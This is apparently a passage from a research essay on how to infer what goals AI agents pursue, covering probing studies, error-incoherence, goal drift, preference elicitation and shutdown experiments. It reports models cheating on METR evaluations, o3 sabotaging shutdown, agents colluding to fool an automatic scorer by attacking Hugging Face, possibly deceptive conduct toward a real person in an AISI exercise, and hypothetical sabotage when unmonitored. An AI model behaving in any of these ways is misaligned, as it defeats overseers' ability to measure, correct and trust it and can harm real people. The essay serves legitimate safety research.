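The researchers trained probes, small separate networks that read what a model represents from its internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It was poor at locating walls, but its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average within two squares of the truth, even on the largest grids. The researchers used another probe to predict the agent's planned moves from activity just before the model began its written reasoning. It predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to decode from the model's activity, but longer plans and the map of the grid were harder.

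Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the map that the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves on the true grid would have been correct on this map. They conclude that many of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not a lack of goal-directedness.

The conclusion is plausible, but the percentage overstates the evidence for it. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest route, so some of the matches would happen by chance. Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves were correct on the true grid and 82.5% on the recovered map, whereas we would expect the reverse if the map showed exactly what the agent believed. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to choose one square for the agent and one for the goal. Allowing several candidate squares improved the match, but it would also make chance matches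 more likely.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether changing the internal activity would change the agent's moves. They copied in activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the next move only when they changed every layer of the network at once. Changing a single layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect. The probes therefore show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves. The researchers acknowledge this and note that they studied a single model in a very simple world.

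### Whether mistakes are consistent

A system that pursues the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of actions that serve no goal. They run a model on the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

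Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the average squared error. Suppose two clerks repeatedly guess the weight of a 10 kg parcel. One always guesses 12 kg, while the other guesses 8 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first clerk's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1.

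Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

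Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

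A critic writing as RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He points out that error-incoherence is only a share of the error, so a model that almost never fails can still score close to 1. He also reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that larger models' errors were at least not reliably more consistent, and that the effect of task length was extremely robust. He added that the measure describes only what failures look like, not how often models fail or how consistent they are when they succeed.

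*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* also questions the effect of length. A short chain of reasoning may make only one or two answers seem plausible, while a long chain could lead to any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions and tell us little about the models. This doubt is reasonable for the multiple-choice results, but it applies less to the programming tasks, which have no fixed list of answers.

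RobertM's most important objection for measuring goals is that bias can come from a lack of ability. A model that has misunderstood some chemistry may choose the same wrong answer every time, even though the answer serves no goal. Error-incoherence therefore can't distinguish a consistent misunderstanding from a consistent wrong goal.

The measure can also make a consistent strategy look like noise. Sohl-Dickstein says a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would reliably bring about an outcome we don't want. But suppose an agent sabotages its work only when its instructions don't mention monitoring, and testers vary the instructions at random. The agent follows one rule throughout, yet its results vary from run to run. The testers would have to group the runs by instruction to see the pattern.

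### Losing the goal during a long run

Goal drift is a change in what an agent works towards during a single run. An agent told to make a website faster might begin by removing slow code and end up tidying files that have no effect on speed. Even a small chance of drift at each step adds up over a long job. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of losing its goal at each step and never recovers it, only about 37% of runs will still be pursuing the original goal after 1,000 steps.

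One of Hägele and colleagues' experiments is indirect evidence that staying on course is a separate skill from aiming for the right target. They trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. When the networks had to continue from their own earlier steps, their errors became less consistent as the sequence went on. As network size increased, the ability to head for the right point improved faster than the ability to follow a long path reliably.

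Error-incoherence compares separate runs, while drift happens within a single run. If 50 website agents all ended up tidying files, all would have drifted, but their failures would be perfectly consistent with each other. Sohl-Dickstein takes the effect of length to suggest that a goal nobody trained for would be inconsistent over time as well as between copies of a model, but comparing runs can't by itself show inconsistency over time. In another reply, the paper's side concedes that the researchers did not study whether errors within a single run are correlated.

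A test for drift also needs a check on capability, because a very long run can reduce a model's skill. Testers could interrupt the website agent late in the job, repeat the original instruction and let it continue from the same point. If it resumed removing slow code and did it well, it had drifted from the goal but kept the skill. If it tried and failed, the long run had probably reduced its skill.

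### When cheating changes the score

In these experiments, a model looks less capable when it pursues its goal only weakly. A capability score can also become unreliable when a model strongly pursues the score itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon, measured in hours of skilled human work, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

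METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate of its ability depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
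| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

An agent's measured success rate depends on how testers score cheating. Suppose an agent solves four tasks out of ten properly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if testers discard the cheating attempts. None of these figures measures how many of the three tasks the agent could have solved properly. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it also had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

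METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It judged, mainly from other test results and the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Everitt and colleagues' formula measures how strongly a system pursues an outcome that researchers must choose themselves, so its result for this model would also depend on their choice. A model that finds the hidden answer is using its abilities very effectively if the chosen outcome is the official score, but failing to apply them if it is a proper solution.

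Cheating on a task doesn't show what goal a model was pursuing. The model might have been aiming for a high score, or it might have thought the instructions allowed any method. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. Testers could learn more by stating the rules more plainly in some runs and removing the exploitable bugs in others. If the model stopped cheating once the rules were plain, a misunderstanding would be the more likely explanation. If it kept cheating under plain rules but solved the same tasks properly once the bugs were removed, it had the ability to solve them and was cheating for the score.

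## What agents pursue beyond the task they were given

An agent that does something nobody asked for may be pursuing its assigned goal further than people intended. For example, a coding agent told to fix a bug might shut down a colleague's program because it slows the tests. Alternatively, training may have given the agent a habit of seeking high scores, so that it rewrites the test instead of fixing the bug. Or the agent may have a goal that nobody assigned and no training reward favoured, such as collecting recordings of birdsong, which it pursues after fixing the bug.

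The reason an agent goes beyond its task affects both how to correct the behavior and whether to expect it in other tasks. Clearer instructions might protect the colleague's program, and better scoring in training might stop the agent from rewriting tests. An interest in birdsong would probably remain after both changes and appear again in unrelated jobs.

### Agents with no task

The most direct way to look for goals that nobody assigned is to give a model no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six language models this way, three times each, with ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote itself a note, which the software used to start the next cycle. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered questions, but it could not act on the outside world.

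Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| What the agent did | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out a project | All 3 of GPT-5, all 3 of o3, 1 of Grok 4 | An o3 agent invented a variant of an algorithm inspired by ants, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading it through |
| Experimented on itself | 2 of Claude Sonnet 4, 1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1 of Grok 4 | A Gemini agent predicted its own next action and got it wrong |
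| Philosophised about its own nature | All 3 of Claude Opus 4.1, 2 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1 of Claude Sonnet 4, 1 of Grok 4 | An Opus agent decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship |

The prompt required the agents to choose what to explore, but it also described them as autonomous, existing in cycles and having the purpose of "continuous exploration". That description made their own existence an obvious topic. Szeider didn't test other prompts, so we can't tell how much of the philosophy came from the wording.

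The consistency between runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Szeider set the models to pick the most probable next word fragment nearly every time, which makes repeated runs more alike. The differences between models are better evidence, because all six received the same instructions.

When given no task, models such as GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects. This fits a habit acquired in training, where developers reward them for completing tasks. Training rewards are a less obvious explanation for the agents' philosophizing, though Szeider thinks all the patterns probably reflect what the models learned from human text. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond its session. That is mild evidence against a general drive for power or survival, but the runs were short and the agents had few tools.

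Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models "free time" with and without tools. Without tools, each model wrote 20 essays, and another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common subjects. With a computer and web search, the models diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A model's favourite essay subject is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with tools.

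### Agents designed to choose their own goals

Some researchers in reinforcement learning deliberately build agents that set their own goals. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". A survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), defines them as agents that generate their own goals and learning signals.

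*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes the main parts of an agent that sets its own goals. At the start of each training episode, the agent draws a goal from a probability distribution. Its policy then chooses actions based on that goal, and a reward function scores the result against it. The environment doesn't have to supply any reward.

The designers of a robot arm that moves blocks might represent each goal as a set of block positions and program the arm to practise most whatever it is improving at fastest. If its success rate has recently risen by 20 percentage points for stacking, 5 for throwing and 0 for pushing, and it picks goals in proportion to those gains, it will practise stacking 80% of the time. Once it has mastered stacking, it will move on to something harder. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments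 with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe this progress from easier goals to harder ones, and stress how much depends on how an agent represents its goals. The arm could choose to build a tower that nobody had thought of, but not to stay switched on, because no arrangement of blocks describes that.

The tower would be an autonomous objective, but people wrote the rule that selected it and the reward that reinforced it. These agents show that a fairly simple machine can choose goals if engineers build it to, so choosing goals doesn't require general intelligence. But they aren't evidence that a machine built for assigned tasks would start to choose goals as it became more capable. Language models are harder to interpret in this respect, because nobody wrote a rule that makes Claude Opus 4.1 think about its identity.

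### Whether consistent choices reveal values

Researchers can also infer goals from a model's choices. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and made each model answer A or B.

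They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Their model treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ², so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of one half, a language model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that one ranking of outcomes explains most of the choices.

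The fit improved as models got larger, and circular preferences became rarer. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

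Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also ranked future changes to their own values lower than smaller models did, but they more strongly opposed outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

The ten-to-one ratio comes from a fitted curve, U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the ratio is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. A model that barely distinguishes 10 lives from 1,000 has a small a, so even a slight preference for one country can produce a very large ratio. The bias may be real, but the size of the ratio partly reflects the model's insensitivity to the number of lives.

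Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, citing preferences that become more coherent as models get larger. But larger models may simply be better at keeping up one character, just as a good novelist could answer hundreds of questions about preferences on a character's behalf more consistently than a poor one could. In that case, coherence is partly a form of task competence.

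Critics have mainly questioned whether the choices are stable and whether they predict anything. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they acted in written dilemmas. When the models could also answer that two values were equal or that it depended, they did so in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. For one large Llama model, discarding those neutral answers raised the correlation between its abstract ranking and the ranking implied by its actions from about 0.2 to 0.7, where 1 would mean identical order. When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive answers remained. Forcing a choice can therefore make a nearly indifferent model appear to have a firm preference.

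*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites further studies in which choices changed with the order of the options, the assigned persona or the presentation of the task. Even experiments on "revealed" preferences often use imaginary choices. Wang and colleagues criticize *Alignment Revisited* (2025) for this, since it told models that they controlled a runaway trolley, a scenario they could easily recognize as imaginary.

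Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences would motivate their work. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models and found coherent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. The outcome was near the top of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. A panel of three language models compared the entries without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each one.

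Entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8%, so the models had room to improve. They also responded to the sponsor's cause, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% against entries written with no cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so this result fits a trained habit better than a goal of the models' own.

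The experiment is strong evidence that a coherent ranking need not motivate a model, but it doesn't show that preferences never affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices with uncertain outcomes describe its later actions substantially better than the preferences it states.

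Wang and colleagues went further and made models do the tasks they chose. They use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one kind of task, and make no claim about feelings. In one experiment, a model could do a short version of a task or one twice as long. Among tasks of equal length, models chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they produced in their free time over questions that real people had asked.

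Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. This is the best evidence so far for goals that are neither assigned nor rewarded, but some of the preferences could come from a habit of seeking high scores. A model that converts each temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius correctly 99.9% of the time will complete a list of 80 without error about 92% of the time, but a list of 160 only about 85% of the time, so such a habit would favour the shorter list. It would not favour a shorter list of metaphors, because a longer one contains no answers to get wrong. Wang and colleagues also had no access to the models as they were before developers trained them as assistants, so they couldn't trace where the preferences came from.

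Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These questions rated 310 Elo points below otherwise similar ones, so a model would choose one over a similar question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on human approval caused this avoidance, which would make it another example of score-seeking.

The preference for contemplative questions is harder to explain by rewards. But choosing such a question from a pair does not show that a model would make an effort to get one. A better test would give a model a dull task and an unmonitored way to switch to something it had previously chosen.

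### A shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported apparent resistance to being switched off. It gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models were also told to finish the problems. They ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually 1,000 times for each version, and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

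| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown will follow the next request | 7% |
| The same, with a warning in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the machine will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative about motive. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when it faced replacement, and resisted even after the work was done. When the model didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the problems or save its progress. The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 attempts each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 attempts, so we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in that exact situation was below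 about 0.3%.

This evidence supports the view that the models pursued an assigned goal further than intended. Palisade's researchers largely agree. They say they never claimed to have found a survival drive and that the models resisted mainly to complete the task. But they add that the same clear instruction didn't remove the behaviour from every model they tried, and that someone who searches hard enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. The DeepMind researchers accept that noise could hide a mild preference for self-preservation.

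People still disagree about how reassuring this is. One of the DeepMind researchers thinks it matters greatly whether a model adopts a goal from its instructions or carries one from job to job, because people can put limits into instructions. A critic replies that a model with no lasting goal could still work out in each new job that staying switched on is useful, and that this would be just as dangerous. The critic's point follows from instrumental convergence. The experiment suggests that an explicit limit still outweighed that reasoning for these models in this situation. It doesn't show whether limits would hold for dangers that nobody thought to mention.

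### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about motive

Two incidents in July 2026 began as tests of hacking skill but affected real organisations, which makes them harder to dismiss as artificial than laboratory tests. "Motive" here means the outcome that best explains what the agents did and wrote.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, though the test's makers hadn't realised this.

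The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, which OpenAI had not built it to do. Their search for a way to make illegitimate success look legitimate led to the attack on Hugging Face.

This is better explained by a habit of seeking scores than by excessive zeal for the assigned job. An agent that cared about finding a real security flaw would gain nothing from a convincing fake. The two explanations are hard to separate fully, because in a test the assignment is partly to get a good score. Some agents also took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others, which we wouldn't expect from agents seeking only their own scores. They may have expected a shared method to help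 them too, or they may have adopted the role of loyal teammates.

Nothing in the investigation points to a goal unrelated to the test. But the investigation doesn't establish that training created the habit, because earlier incidents during training were outside its scope. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened such behaviour.

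AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident later that month. It ran a security exercise 122 times and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and the other five models tested took none. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters.

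In one sequence, Mythos 5 was persistently and possibly deceptively engaged with a real person, though nobody had specifically instructed it to behave that way. Deception can serve an assigned goal, so this behavior doesn't by itself show that the model had a new final goal. The simplest reading is that the agents pursued the exercise beyond its limits. Some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, but this is weak evidence that they planned beyond the run, since people also leave things behind when they are in a hurry.

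It is also unclear whether the agents knew their targets were real. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the targets as "in practice, real people and organisations". An agent that mistook a real person for part of the exercise would have made a dangerous error, but its motive would differ from that of an agent that knew the person was real. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI asked for "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident.

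### Whether competence could have predicted these objectives

Task competence does predict some of an agent's behavior. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, more capable models had more consistent preferences, a stronger aversion to tedious work and busier free time. The correlation between capability and inconsistent choices was −0.67, so differences in capability accounted for about 45% of the variation in inconsistency between models. Breaking into a company also takes considerable skill, so low scores would have correctly predicted that a weak model would not do it.

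Competence predicts much less about what a model will choose. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 57 on the capability index that Wang and colleagues used, but with the same tools and free time, one read astronomy news and the other drew mathematical patterns. Capability also didn't determine what individual agents did in the Hugging Face case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an agent that came across the attack and refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

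The general kind of trouble was predictable without any benchmark. Jenner and Treutlein had argued that systems given extremely hard objectives would tend to find ways to meet them that their makers didn't want, and an impossible task with an automatic scorer is an extreme case. That forecast depends on the situation and on how developers train agents. A high score on solvable tasks would not have shown whether an agent would report an impossible task or try to fool the scorer.

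A forecasting contest could measure how well competence predicts whether agents overstep their tasks. Researchers would choose several models and ask forecasters how often each would overstep in a set of new situations. One group would see only the models' capability scores. A second would also see a description of how developers had trained them, and a third would see all of this plus how the models behaved in a few small trials. Suppose two equally capable models overstep in 2% and 20% of runs. Forecasters with only the capability scores would have to give both the same figure, perhaps 11%. If the better-informed groups did no better across many models, competence would be a more useful guide to objectives than the evidence so far suggests.

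To identify the source of an objective, researchers would need to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changed with it:

| Change | Assigned goal pursued too far | Habit of seeking scores | Goal neither assigned nor rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the scorer and convince the agent that it has gone | Overstepping continues | Overstepping mostly stops | Overstepping continues |
| State that a limit takes precedence over the task | Overstepping stops | Overstepping continues if breaking the limit seems to raise the score | Overstepping continues where the agent expects nobody to notice |
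| Cancel the task | Overstepping stops | The agent stops or looks for another score | The agent keeps pursuing the same outcome |
| Assign an unrelated task | The agent seeks whatever helps with the new task | The agent seeks the new score | The same outcome appears again |

The DeepMind researchers made two changes of this kind when they clarified which instruction came first and moved the shutdown to the end of the task. For the Hugging Face agents, removing the scorer would be the most useful change. Researchers could give the same models the same impossible tasks on a sealed network, and tell half of them that a person would read their report and that nobody would score it. If those agents reported that the task was impossible, they had been pursuing the score. If they still tried to fake a success, researchers would have to look for another explanation, starting with whether the agents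 believed what they had been told.
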